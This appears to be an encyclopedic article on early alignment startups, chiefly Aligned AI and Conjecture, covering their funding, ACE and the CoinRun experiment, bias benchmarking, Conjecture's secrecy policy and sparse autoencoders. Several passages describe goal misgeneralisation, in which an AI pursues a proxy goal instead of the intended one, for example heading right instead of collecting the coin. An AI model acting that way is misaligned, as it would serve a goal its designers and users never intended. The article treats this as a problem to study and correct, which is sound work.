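# Aligned AI, the early alignment startups and the market for AI safety companies

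## What an alignment company is and why founders chose the form

An alignment company is a for-profit firm whose stated main purpose is to solve or reduce the alignment problem in artificial intelligence (AI). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Several founders set up such companies around 2022, and the clearest cases are Aligned AI in Oxford and Conjecture in London. Both planned to pay for research by selling shares and products, at a time when most alignment researchers worked at universities, grant-funded institutes or large AI developers.

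Armstrong's *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (2022), a public question-and-answer session with the founders of Aligned AI, gives a simple illustration of the problem. Suppose people want a very capable system to preserve a world with happy people in it, and they explain this by showing it videos of happy people. Training on the videos could produce a system that tries to make people happy, or one that tries to make more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training material better. The system could learn it without any attack or faulty code, because the videos are compatible with both goals.

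### Alignment, security and compliance

Companies sell several things under the name of AI safety, and a bank with an AI assistant on its website might buy all of them. AI security protects the system and its users against attack and misuse. A security firm would try to trick the assistant into giving out another customer's card details before a criminal does, or install software that blocks such requests. Compliance means showing a regulator, an auditor or a business partner that the assistant meets the rules that apply to it, usually with test records, documents and certificates. Alignment concerns what the assistant pursues when nobody is attacking it and no rule covers the case. If the bank trained it to raise customer satisfaction, it may give customers sound advice about a loan, or the advice they like to hear.

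The work overlaps, since one test of the assistant can serve all these purposes, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. An assistant can resist every known trick and have its paperwork in order, yet still pursue the wrong goal. People in the field often count all such firms together. For example, *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024) groups Lakera, which secures access to language models, with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and more than 20 startups that evaluate models.

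Readers pointed out to the founders early on that buyers were more familiar with some of these goods than with others. Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) proposed to begin with "alignment as a service" for AI systems of limited ability. A commenter named Mauricio advised the company to sell this service as part of a wider package covering bias, privacy and other concerns that clients already had, so that it would not have to persuade them to pay for something new. A reader gave much the same advice, with security in place of bias and privacy, in a comment on *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), an essay by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

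### How a startup and a charity pay for research

A startup raises money by selling newly issued shares to investors in successive rounds. Individual "angel" investors often come first, then a seed round, then a larger Series A round once the company has something to show. Much of the later money comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. The price of the new shares implies a valuation for the whole firm. If a fund pays the company £2 million for shares that make up 20% of it after the sale, the valuation is £10 million, and founders who owned everything before now own 80%. The valuation is a price agreed between a few people who expect future growth, and is not evidence that the company's technology works. Investors mostly get their money back when a larger company buys the firm or when the firm lists its shares on a stock exchange.

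A charity cannot sell shares to raise money. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay for founders with altruistic aims, compares a typical nonprofit, which raises donations, spends them and raises more, with a typical startup, which raises capital and spends it to reach revenue. The essay argues that in both cases an organisation's real goals tend to drift towards whatever keeps the money coming.

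Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment institute in Berkeley, California, is the natural comparison for the companies of 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, recommended four grants to it totalling $9.42 million for general support, then added $10.7 million over 18 months and later a further $5.3 million. Redwood therefore did not need paying customers, but it depended heavily on one donor. According to the EA Forum's entry on the institute, by July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so almost nine-tenths of this money came from Open Philanthropy.

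### From OpenAI to the companies of 2022

Tying a company's legal form to a safety purpose predates the alignment startups. OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, and its founders said that not needing a financial return would help its research (OpenAI, 2015). Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that OpenAI's backers were putting in $1 billion.

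This arrangement lasted a little over three years. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that employees should be able to receive equity as they would at a startup. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. When OpenAI later explained its plans to restructure again, it said it would need hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the Longterm Wiki, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of this type of US company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls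 the for-profit.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and, unlike OpenAI, it was a company from the start. Weiss (2026) treats the two firms as pioneers of what he calls Aligned Structuring, a deliberate division of control and economic rights among entrepreneurs, investors and other stakeholders, meant to keep business decisions in line with the mission. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. How well such structures withstand pressure to make a profit is a separate dispute.

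The companies of 2022 were much smaller and did not set out to lead that race. Aligned AI launched in February 2022, and EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation. Its research started from Armstrong's work on how a system could extend a learned goal to new situations. Conjecture announced itself on 8 April (Conjecture 2022). Its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open language models. They considered Redwood the existing safety organisation closest to them in spirit. Although the two had similar research interests, Redwood was a nonprofit and Conjecture was a for-profit company.

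### What the 2022 founders argued

Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong's co-founder, said that while the two were working on safety research, she would ask him how alignment methods would get into the AI systems people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build them in. "But what about everybody else?" she would reply. She presented Aligned AI as the answer. Large laboratories employ researchers who can turn a technical paper into working code. A retailer or insurer that trains its own model usually has no such team, so methods that exist only in papers never reach it.

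A participant in the session asked why such firms would buy the product if governments did not regulate the problem. The founders compared it to computer-aided design software, which engineers buy without being legally required to because they want their bridges to stay up. They added that unsafe AI also costs companies money in public relations and settlements. Gorman also argued that a company could hire able, altruistic people by paying them well to work on alignment itself. Many such people were "earning to give", which meant taking well-paid jobs in order to donate part of their income.

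Gorman's question is a good reason to turn alignment methods into usable tools. It is less clearly a reason to charge for them, since a charity could give the same tools away and perhaps spread them faster. A company can add paid staff who fit the tool to each customer's system, if customers pay enough to keep those staff employed.

Conjecture's founders wrote that a for-profit with products on the market would let them scale investment quickly while keeping as much research freedom as possible, and that a wide choice of investors would let them pick those who supported the mission. The next day Adam Shimi, one of the early staff, invited questions in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). Leahy replied there that the founders had wanted an eight-digit sum, at least $10 million, to start at once. He said grant-makers at the time were good at small and medium grants but had little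 interest in giving that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas, and that their money came with more hurdles and conditions than venture capital. Within five years, he wanted Conjecture to be able to use a billion dollars to run many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own line of alignment research.

The grants to Redwood partly support Leahy's argument. The first four totaled just under $10 million, but the next, in August 2022, exceeded that amount by itself. Leahy noted that funders' habits seemed to be changing. He also said his reasoning depended on circumstances, and that Conjecture's strategy would change if large donors offered contracts worth $200 million a year for alignment work. He was judging the funding market of 2021 and early 2022, and did not claim that companies do better research than charities.

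Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, raised three concerns with Leahy: donors seemed to have plenty of money, products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and profitable products are especially likely to speed up the race between developers. Conjecture had not yet chosen a product, but Leahy replied that he expected separate teams to build products on top of its internal software, so product work would compete little with alignment work. He also thought existing AI capabilities already offered more commercial openings than anyone could use, so the company would not need to push them further.

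The other half of the plan was for the founders to keep control of the company, and the announcement stated that their control was complete. Another participant asked what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interest if it were the first to build a very powerful aligned system. Leahy answered that people have no reliable way to guarantee such a thing to one another. He pointed to his past conduct and pledged to remain in control. Founder control can protect a company's purpose from its investors, but it does not protect outsiders if the founders change their minds.

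### The general case for companies

Two years later, in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, vaniver (2024) and co-authors from the consulting firm AE Studio developed similar reasons into a programme. They argued that more money is available for investment than for donation, and that successful firms would produce experienced employees with the means to fund the next projects. Investors could also pay for speculative experiments that existing organisations hesitate to attempt. For researchers who cannot tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole, they recommended working on a smaller problem that has customers, whose reactions would serve as a signal. They acknowledged in a footnote that this signal reflects what society believes about the problem, which may differ from the truth.

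Mawby and Landes rely more on contact with real deployments. They compare AI with card payments. A card purchase passes through several companies, each of which can stop fraud, although in principle the bank could stop it all. An AI product likewise passes through many firms outside the laboratory that trained the model, and a supplier to those firms learns which failures occur. They argue that revenue is a "reality check" missing for grant-funded researchers, who can work for years on the wrong question as long as they persuade funders and colleagues. They also stress that a company can use shares to recruit early employees. On capital, they cite an estimate of about $190 billion of venture money in AI in 2025. They also cite a $180 million round for one startup, Flapping Airplanes, which they compare with a year's spending by some of the largest AI safety grant-makers.

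Those figures cover all investment in AI, and a safety firm can attract some of that money only if investors expect the firm to find customers. Similarly, the argument from revenue works best where a failure directly harms the buyer, as when a bank's assistant leaks card details. It is much weaker for the problem that Armstrong and Leahy cared about most, the behaviour of future systems far more capable than those customers use today.

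Critics also worried that startups might advance AI capabilities or drift from alignment into ordinary AI development. AE Studio replied in its post that capabilities researchers already outnumber alignment researchers by orders of magnitude, so a few more firms would make little difference. One co-author went further in the comments and guessed, without data, that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety. Another commenter objected that a venture fund spreads its risk over many companies, while a founder who takes the same risks has only one. Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, conceded that safety startups might pursue what appeals to investors at the expense of the most useful work.

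Another comment, from an employee of an AI startup, is in tension with Gorman's reasoning. The employee expected that investors would most likely profit if a big AI developer bought the startup, and noted that this discourages a startup from publishing its findings. If so, a company founded to bring alignment to everyone else could end up owned by a large laboratory.

Most of those who made the general case stood to gain if readers accepted it. AE Studio invited readers to hire it for consulting work, offered to show investors safety startups that were raising money, and planned to incubate such startups itself. Vaniver disclosed that he and his husband held OpenAI units and stakes in other AI startups. Mawby was building an AI safety company when the essay appeared, and Landes worked for BlueDot, which runs an incubator programme for founders. A similar appeal from Andon Labs also comes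 from a startup founder, who cites personal experience of hiring. It argues that people will pay to have AI problems solved once those problems hurt them, and that the field has too few builders. These interests were openly disclosed and do not make the arguments wrong. Mawby and Landes also acknowledged that safety products can be difficult to sell, and wrote that someone still has to test whether AI safety products sell as well as safety products in other industries.

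## Aligned AI and its attempt to sell concept extrapolation

Rebecca Gorman met Stuart Armstrong when he gave a talk on a worry they shared, that an AI system relying only on people's behaviour will misjudge what they want. According to Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, they did research together and then founded Aligned AI. Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The profile *Stuart Armstrong* on the OECD's AI policy site credits him with originating the approach the company set out to develop.

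Aligned AI was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to its entry in the UK company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*. Armstrong announced the venture in a post on 17 February 2022. The register lists it as a private limited company, the ordinary form for a small British business. The EA Forum's entry describes it as a benefit corporation, but UK law has no separate company form by that name. When a reader asked whether Aligned AI was a British or an American public-benefit corporation, Armstrong replied only that it was based in the UK "currently".

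### The claim and the doubts

Armstrong first called his approach value extrapolation, and the company later called it concept extrapolation. It means extending what people want in familiar situations to situations that nobody described to the system. In the public question-and-answer session of March 2022, Armstrong wrote that solving this problem was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". It would be necessary because a capable system will eventually meet cases outside its training, and almost sufficient because a system that extended values correctly could draw the right conclusions from incomplete or badly expressed wishes. He also expected progress on it to make other alignment methods easier, so that solving 10% of AI safety in this way would bring more than 10% of the benefit.

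Aligned AI planned to begin with "alignment as a service" because Armstrong believed that the method would work for weak systems as well as strong ones, and that ordinary companies would value software that became cautious and asked for guidance when its instructions were ambiguous. In the longer term, the company wanted alignment methods to be used throughout the industry before anyone built a system with general human-level abilities.

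Readers of the founding post wanted to know what had changed. One who had followed Armstrong's work for years voted the post down because it announced that the problem had become solvable but did not explain the new idea. Armstrong's reply explained his confidence but did not describe a method. He said that the problem felt central to alignment in a way that other approaches had not, and that he had generated some key concepts.

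Another reader thought the plan resembled coherent extrapolated volition, a much older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and asked what progress there had been in the past decade. That proposal is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control. Armstrong said that it extrapolates the person, whereas his approach extends concepts from one model of the world to another and can begin without knowledge of human psychology. A tool that extends the concept "pedestrian" to a new street is much easier to imagine as a company's product than a model of idealised humanity. But Armstrong's approach leaves open whose judgement should settle a disputed case. Asked about this, the company said it would first aim for a solution acceptable to one given person and generalise from there.

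Armstrong found it harder to explain how one would recognise success. He first said that one would need to know the algorithm's inner workings and prove theorems about it, since watching its behaviour would not be enough. When pressed, he compared the problem to the moon landing as it looked in 1968, when NASA could not rehearse the whole landing but could solve and test the parts, then argue that they would work together. For value extrapolation, he wanted good results wherever full testing was possible, strong theory for extreme situations, and evidence that adversaries had tried and failed to break the system. The questioner replied that most alignment researchers were already aiming for these things, and that a theory of extreme situations looked about as hard as understanding machine generalisation as a whole. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel.

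The commercial questions were blunter. One reader asked which systems the company could already align, at what price, and whether it could align a language model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. The commenter who had advised selling alignment as part of a wider package also urged the company to hire people with sales and marketing experience, because persuading customers might be as difficult as the technical work. Another commenter suggested a partnership with a firm that already sold services for trustworthy AI. Aligned AI welcomed the suggestions.

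A more sympathetic reader guessed from Armstrong's recent work that the company would train several models on the same data, treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input, and then perhaps ask a human for help. This was quite close to what Aligned AI published the following year. The reader thought the approach was promising, but worried that immediate customers would distract the company from problems specific to far more capable systems.

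### How the method works

The method addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a cleaning robot might move easily through a new house but hide the dirt under the carpets. A robot that falls over on an unfamiliar floor has a different problem, because it has lost a skill.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use a formal definition from an earlier study by Di Langosco and colleagues. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Let R be the reward that the designers intend and R′ some other reward. Let E be the training environments and E′ the changed environments in which the agent later operates. The agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, is π, and π(R) is the policy that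 would earn the most of reward R. The agent misgeneralises if there is an R′ for which:

- in E, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- in E′, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R)

In training, an agent that pursues R′ therefore behaves just like one that pursues R, so the designers cannot tell them apart by watching. In the example with videos of happy people, R would be a world with happy people in it and R′ would be a large supply of such videos. More training examples of the same kind would not help, because each fits both goals. Armstrong and colleagues argue that training tends to produce the simplest goal compatible with the data, which may not be the intended one.

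Aligned AI's answer was ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It looks for differences between new data and the training data, and uses them to form rival hypotheses about the goal, all of which fit the training data. The agent can then act prudently by pursuing the hypotheses together, or it can show a person what each would mean in practice and ask which is right. In the video example, Armstrong said a system would be safer if it considered that people might have meant real happiness and then pursued both goals.

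This method belongs to a family of techniques called diversification, which train several models and then identify the best one for the new setting. An earlier technique, DivDis, trains a single model with several output "heads". All the heads must fit the training examples, but they are penalised when their predictions on new, unlabelled data carry information about one another. This encourages each head to learn a different pattern. According to Armstrong and colleagues, nobody to their knowledge had applied diversification to reinforcement learning before.

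Pursuing both goals protects people only if the intended goal is among the candidates. The protection also depends on how the system weighs the goals. If making videos is much easier than helping people, a system that maximises the average of the two scores could still spend most of its effort on videos.

A participant in the 2022 session raised a broader version of this problem. Suppose people train a system on rooms containing chess boards and tell it which rooms they prefer. Outside those rooms, the system encounters things its trainers never thought to mention and could not review in full. Armstrong replied that an AI which knows how easily values go wrong would behave much more cautiously. The participant then asked whether such a system would act on the values it knew and risk damaging others, or wait, and how long it would wait, since some value might always be missing. The company's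 best-known test could not answer that question because it had only two candidate goals.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI created in 2018 to test how well agents cope with new levels. An agent starts on the left and has to collect a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. The level ends if the agent touches lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the coin and nothing for anything else.

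In the original game, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities realised in 2021 that this made the game a test of goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in every training level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent's behaviour shows which goal it learned.

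Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. They then tested it, without reward, on 50,000 different levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent that always heads right will often run into the coin on the way, so they compared it with a baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The baseline collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the standard agent's small lead could come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Recordings of the game also suggest that the standard agent was heading right rather than seeking the coin. In one level it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

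The ACE agent trained on the same kind of levels, where it learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

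From this point the researchers built two versions of the agent. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of both candidate rewards. For the full agent, a person looked at two images, each of a situation that scored highly under one candidate, and chose the image that matched the intended goal. The full agent then practised for another 100,000 time steps in the changed levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward instead of the game's score.

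| Agent | What it pursues | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing learned; always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | The goal it picked up in training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | The average of both candidate goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Full ACE agent | The candidate goal that a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

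The full ACE agent also behaved differently. It turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. In another level, monsters blocked the way to the right. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach it. These examples are better evidence of a changed goal than the scores alone, although they were selected.

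Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the two agents' leads over the baseline, where 16.20 points is about 4.5 times 3.63 points. The full agent collected the coin in only about 21% more levels than the standard agent. Subtracting a baseline is reasonable here, because coins collected by accident are not evidence of the agent's goal, but the ratio is sensitive to the choice of baseline. If the simple agent used as the baseline had scored 50%, the same two results would have given a ratio of about 2.4.

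The agent uses no new reward information in the new environment, according to the paper's abstract. It didn't use the game's own score, but the full agent did receive one bit of human feedback, which identified the right reward. The prudent agent's 65.42% is therefore the better measure of what ACE achieved without help. According to a footnote, the agent will ultimately choose the reward itself, but this is left to later papers. Kahn's article reported the 72% without mentioning the human choice, and described ACE as testing which hypothesis best explains the new data. In CoinRun, unrewarded images alone could not have identified the right goal, because a picture of a coin in the middle of a level is compatible with either one.

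Asking a person one question is a small burden, and a customer might gladly accept it. The question was easy, though, because two pictures could show the difference between the goals. An agent that handles insurance claims or a company's purchasing might have many more than two rival goals, and their differences might be impossible to show in a pair of pictures.

The same article gave 59% as the previous best software's score. The figure came from Aligned AI's own run of a standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that it differs considerably from the result in the original misgeneralisation study. They add that one of that study's researchers considered the new scoring method reasonable and confirmed that the study had used a different baseline. Aligned AI's press release claimed that the company was the first to surpass the benchmark. The figures published in 2023 support the narrower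 claim that ACE beat a standard agent the company had trained and scored itself.

The full agent practised in the changed levels and the standard agent did not, so familiarity with them could explain a little of its lead. The extra practice was only 0.05% of the standard agent's training, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The paper has no result for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which makes it hard to judge how much of the remaining 28% was achievable. It also gives only one score per agent, without showing how much scores vary between training runs.

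The largest obstacle for outsiders was that ACE was proprietary. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but omits how it turned images into candidate rewards. Other researchers could repeat the standard agent's training and check the arithmetic, but they could not rerun ACE, try it on another game, or see how far its design depended on knowing that CoinRun contains a coin and a right-hand edge. Gorman told Kahn that a patent was pending. A company whose business depends on its method has good reason to keep it private, but an alignment method needs outside scrutiny more than most software does, because its purpose is to behave well in cases its makers did not foresee.

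The paper's title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralisation, but its conclusion describes success in one test environment as a good start and expresses hope that ACE could scale to a full solution. The evidence supports the conclusion much better than the title.

### From a benchmark to something customers could use

Gorman saw uses for ACE in robotics. A robot that learned in a simulator to pick up a cup should also be able to pick up cups of other shapes, in other rooms and under different lighting, and it should work safely near people without being caged. She also suggested using ACE for content moderation, and Kahn reports that it had done well on a test for detecting toxic language.

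The experiment was far from uses such as self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. By Kahn's account, the training data had only shown pedestrians on crossings, so the software had learned to detect crossings. ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in new places before it found the right goal. Kahn points out that only "zero-shot" learning, in which a system gets the first unfamiliar case right, would have saved the woman. Armstrong said he had seen good progress with 25 examples and wanted to reach zero-shot learning.

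The company's work on gender bias addressed a problem that buyers already knew about. In September 2023 it published a ranking of 13 chatbots with Haia, another Oxford organisation. According to SiliconANGLE's *A new study finds ChatGPT is quite gender-biased* (2023), the ranking used an algorithm called FaAIr, which gives a model male and female versions of the same prompt and measures how much the outputs differ. *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, a set of slides by Gorman and Armstrong, starts with a simple example in which a model completes the phrase "Women don't belong in" and then the same phrase about men. FaAIr averaged the differences over many prompts, separately for professional settings and for fiction.

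GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, showed the least bias. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, Databricks' Dolly 2.0 and a model from Stability AI showed the most. ChatGPT-4 ranked as the most biased in professional settings but near the middle in fiction, so its bias would matter more to a firm choosing a model for recruitment than to a firm choosing one for storytelling. Armstrong said the industry needed numerical benchmarks to track improvements.

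FaAIr is practical because it can score any chatbot without a new theory of values. But the score measures differences in a chatbot's answers, and some differences are appropriate. For example, a model that gives men and women different advice on cancer screening may be accurate. A weak model could also score well because it responds less to any detail in a prompt. Buyers can use the ranking to decide where to look, but people still have to read the answers to judge whether the differences do harm.

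Measuring whether a chatbot treats men and women differently is useful, but it does not extend a goal to an unfamiliar situation, which was Aligned AI's founding idea. The company continued to present concept extrapolation as its core technology. Its press release *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI* lists the bias ranking beside its work on concept extrapolation, which the company says improves results on unfamiliar data and helps models behave safely while they wait for human feedback.

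In August 2023, Gorman told Lev-Ram that her team was building an alternative to OpenAI, with a model whose concepts would match human ones. She expected the added safety to make AI cheaper and quicker to deploy. She also said that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle, but neither Lev-Ram nor Kahn names a paying customer. The inquiries might have reflected general excitement about chatbots as much as demand for alignment.

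### What became of the company

Aligned AI was small. It closed a $730,000 angel round in 2023. The CoinRun paper lists five people, but only Gorman and Armstrong gave the company as their affiliation. Another of the five, Oliver Daniels-Koch, had been due to answer questions for Aligned AI in March 2022 but is listed under Charles River Analytics. This suggests the company relied on outside collaborators, although the paper doesn't show how many staff it had.

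In spring 2024 Companies House listed Aligned AI as an active software development company with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. Its most recent accounts covered the year to the end of 2022. The next set was due by 30 September 2024, but it is unclear whether the company filed it. It is also unclear whether the company still trades in late 2026, how many people it employs, or whether it ever had regular customers. A company can be listed as active without having any sales.

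Armstrong has not given up the idea. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), posted on 31 August 2026, proposes a new research programme or commercial entity to pursue what he now calls value generalisation. It describes ACE as earlier work, and Armstrong is seeking investment or grants for a small team. Aligned AI would be the obvious home for the project if it were well funded and gaining customers, but the post does not treat it as the project's home. This is indirect evidence that the first attempt did not grow as planned, though it does not show whether the company has closed.

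Under the new plan, a system must first recognise that its situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values, then work out which features should guide its decision, and finally make the decision, criticise it and improve it with outside feedback. Armstrong promises public benchmarks for these steps, which would address one weakness of the CoinRun work.

Armstrong also describes a difficulty with such benchmarks. Aligned AI once recreated the old machine-learning story of a classifier that learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs of tanks were taken in bad weather. ACE separated "darkness" from "tankiness". Armstrong concedes that a well-trained image model could probably pass this test too, because its training data include so many tanks and forests. He does not count this as generalisation, since the extra data make the test cases familiar, but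 a customer who wants to recognise tanks may not care about the difference. Improvements in general-purpose models therefore remove some of the easy cases that a small alignment company could use to demonstrate its product, even if the hard cases remain.

A related objection is that capable AI might solve the problem without a special method. A system able to do science has to notice when its model no longer fits the world, form rival explanations and test them. In CoinRun, it could consider both goals, then ask a person or try each one. Armstrong answers that knowing what people would want is different from acting on it, so the ability helps only if designers build it into the system's goals. He adds that scientists can discard a failed concept, as they did with vitalism, but a system told to avoid human suffering cannot drop "suffering" when the concept becomes hard to apply.

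Armstrong's reasons for choosing a company have also shifted. In 2022 Gorman wanted to bring alignment to everyone outside the large laboratories. Armstrong still wants to sell the technology if it proves safe, but he now expects it to make AI more capable, perhaps dangerously so. He argues that a company can keep such research secret or patent it, and can license it to a trustworthy body on conditions. An academic institute would normally benefit from openness and outside criticism, but he thinks the possible need for secrecy reduces that advantage. His argument depends on the danger being real, because if the method is only a modest improvement, secrecy would mainly prevent others from finding its faults, as it did with ACE.

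Armstrong proposes an independent ethics board that would own the company's intellectual property and could block its use. He doubts this would be enough, because staff and investors would come under pressure to override a board that seemed fussy and cost them money, and he does not expect to be immune himself. Citing OpenAI's experience, he notes that a board has little power if employees can leave together and continue the work at a partner organisation. He would therefore let the board order a "pivot to immediate profit", in which the company would give up the dangerous research and earn money from safer ideas it had set aside. This assumes that customers would want to buy something based on those ideas.

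## Conjecture, Elicit and Encultured AI: three companies that changed course

Conjecture began with far more money and people than Aligned AI. It raised about $10 million in its first year and grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. The company first pursued several kinds of alignment research, then dropped most of them for a single programme, cognitive emulation, which it also tried to sell. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, its chief executive, announced that the project was ending. Elicit and Encultured AI, which also grew out of alignment research, changed course too, but each kept a different part of its original purpose.

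### Conjecture's research plan

Much of the plan Conjecture announced in April 2022 concerned interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers at the time often traced small circuits inside a network, and Conjecture wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. It proposed, for example, to find and edit individual facts stored in a language model, or to train one model to label the parts of another. It also planned to compare approaches to alignment and revisit ideas that researchers had dropped too quickly.

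Conjecture also proposed treating a language model as a simulator and the characters it produces as "simulacra", whereas people often picture a capable AI as an agent with one goal. A language model learns to continue text, which may come from a doctor, a fraudster or a character in a novel. On this view, a fraudster in a story has goals, but the model that writes his lines need not share them. Researchers would then have to ask which characters a prompt produces, as well as whether the model has a goal of its own.

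Two people writing together as janus developed the idea in a long post in 2022. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous assessment of Conjecture, called the framing helpful for newcomers but not very original, and objected to the confidence of its more speculative claims. One was that a model that adopted the persona of a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent, which the 2022 post did not support with a rigorous argument or experiment. Conjecture later concluded that it had invested too much in the post, because experienced researchers with their own intuitions about such models had not found it useful. A reader who defended the company disagreed, and wrote that the framing had made a huge difference to many people.

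Adam Shimi ran the incubator, called Refine, to help newcomers develop original research directions. In the April 2022 question session, Shimi said he would select mainly for resourcefulness, and that experience in alignment could be a drawback if it tied people to one view of the problem. Leahy added that the incubator had nothing to do with the company's commercial work. Shimi's later retrospective suggests that Refine did not achieve its goals, and he moved on to other projects.

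Conjecture chose to train its own language models, although Redwood seemed to do its research with publicly available ones. Leahy gave several reasons for the expense. Researchers who control the training can build the same model in several sizes and test whether an alignment technique still works as the model grows. They can also watch a model change during training, and study properties that may appear only in models close to the most advanced ones, most of which were private. Conjecture would also use the models for products.

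This brought Conjecture close to the business it was worried about. Its website called it "an artificial general intelligence company", and a participant asked how a new company of that kind would avoid adding to the race. Leahy replied that the wording was "overzealous" and would change. He said that Conjecture took artificial general intelligence seriously but did not aim to bring it closer, and admitted that he knew of no reliable way to prove this to competitors.

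### Secrecy by default

Before Conjecture published any result, it reviewed internally whether the result might be an "infohazard", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Someone who understands why a model fails may also learn how to make it more powerful. Leahy explained that keeping results private by default forced the company to think about each one while it could still choose not to release it. EleutherAI, which he had co-founded, continued to publish its models.

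The policy also divided work into separate projects, so employees might not know the details of their colleagues' projects, or even that the projects existed. Leahy, the "appointed infohazard coordinator", had access to everything. Conjecture published the policy in July 2022, hoping others would adopt it. It later reported that many had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

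An exchange in the question session shows how this hindered outsiders. A researcher asked a basic question about the research plan, which was whether interpretability tools built for current models would still work on more general systems that make decisions in the real world. Leahy said yes, but added that the reasons might be hazardous to share, so he would first put them through internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided, and no answer appears beneath the question.

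Secrecy may be reasonable for a particular dangerous result, but when it is the default, outsiders cannot distinguish a company's unpublished successes from its unpublished failures. Conjecture also had little track record to reassure them. According to the critique, another weakness was that the policy was internal, so Leahy or a majority of the owners could abandon it if it became commercially inconvenient.

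### The sparse-autoencoder result

One of Conjecture's more influential publications was a short interim report from December 2022, with Lee Sharkey as lead author. It addressed an obstacle called superposition. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to reuse the neurons in different combinations. A single neuron might respond to French text, legal citations and pictures of dogs, so a researcher learns very little from studying that neuron by itself.

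Sharkey and his colleagues tried to separate these mixed signals with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to copy the activity of the first after passing it through a wider middle layer. Let x be the list of neuron activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder computes

- h = ReLU(Wx + b), a longer list in which negative values become zero
- x̂ = Dh, an attempt to rebuild x from that list

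Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|hᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the middle layer, with α setting how heavily. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each input from only a few active entries of h, each of which adds one fixed direction, a column of D. If the original network combines a few concepts at a time, these directions should correspond to the concepts.

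The researchers first tested the method on artificial data. They chose more directions than there were dimensions and mixed a few of them to make each example. They could then compare the directions the autoencoder found with the ones they had chosen. With a suitable penalty and a large enough middle layer, it recovered the original directions almost perfectly. They then tried a small language model. Nobody knows the true concepts there, so they had to rely on indirect signs, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes found the same directions. These results were suggestive but much less clear.

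The artificial test shows that the method works when the data have the assumed structure, but not that language models have this structure. A direction that people can name may also not be the one the model uses to reach its answer. The report was explicitly preliminary. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s.

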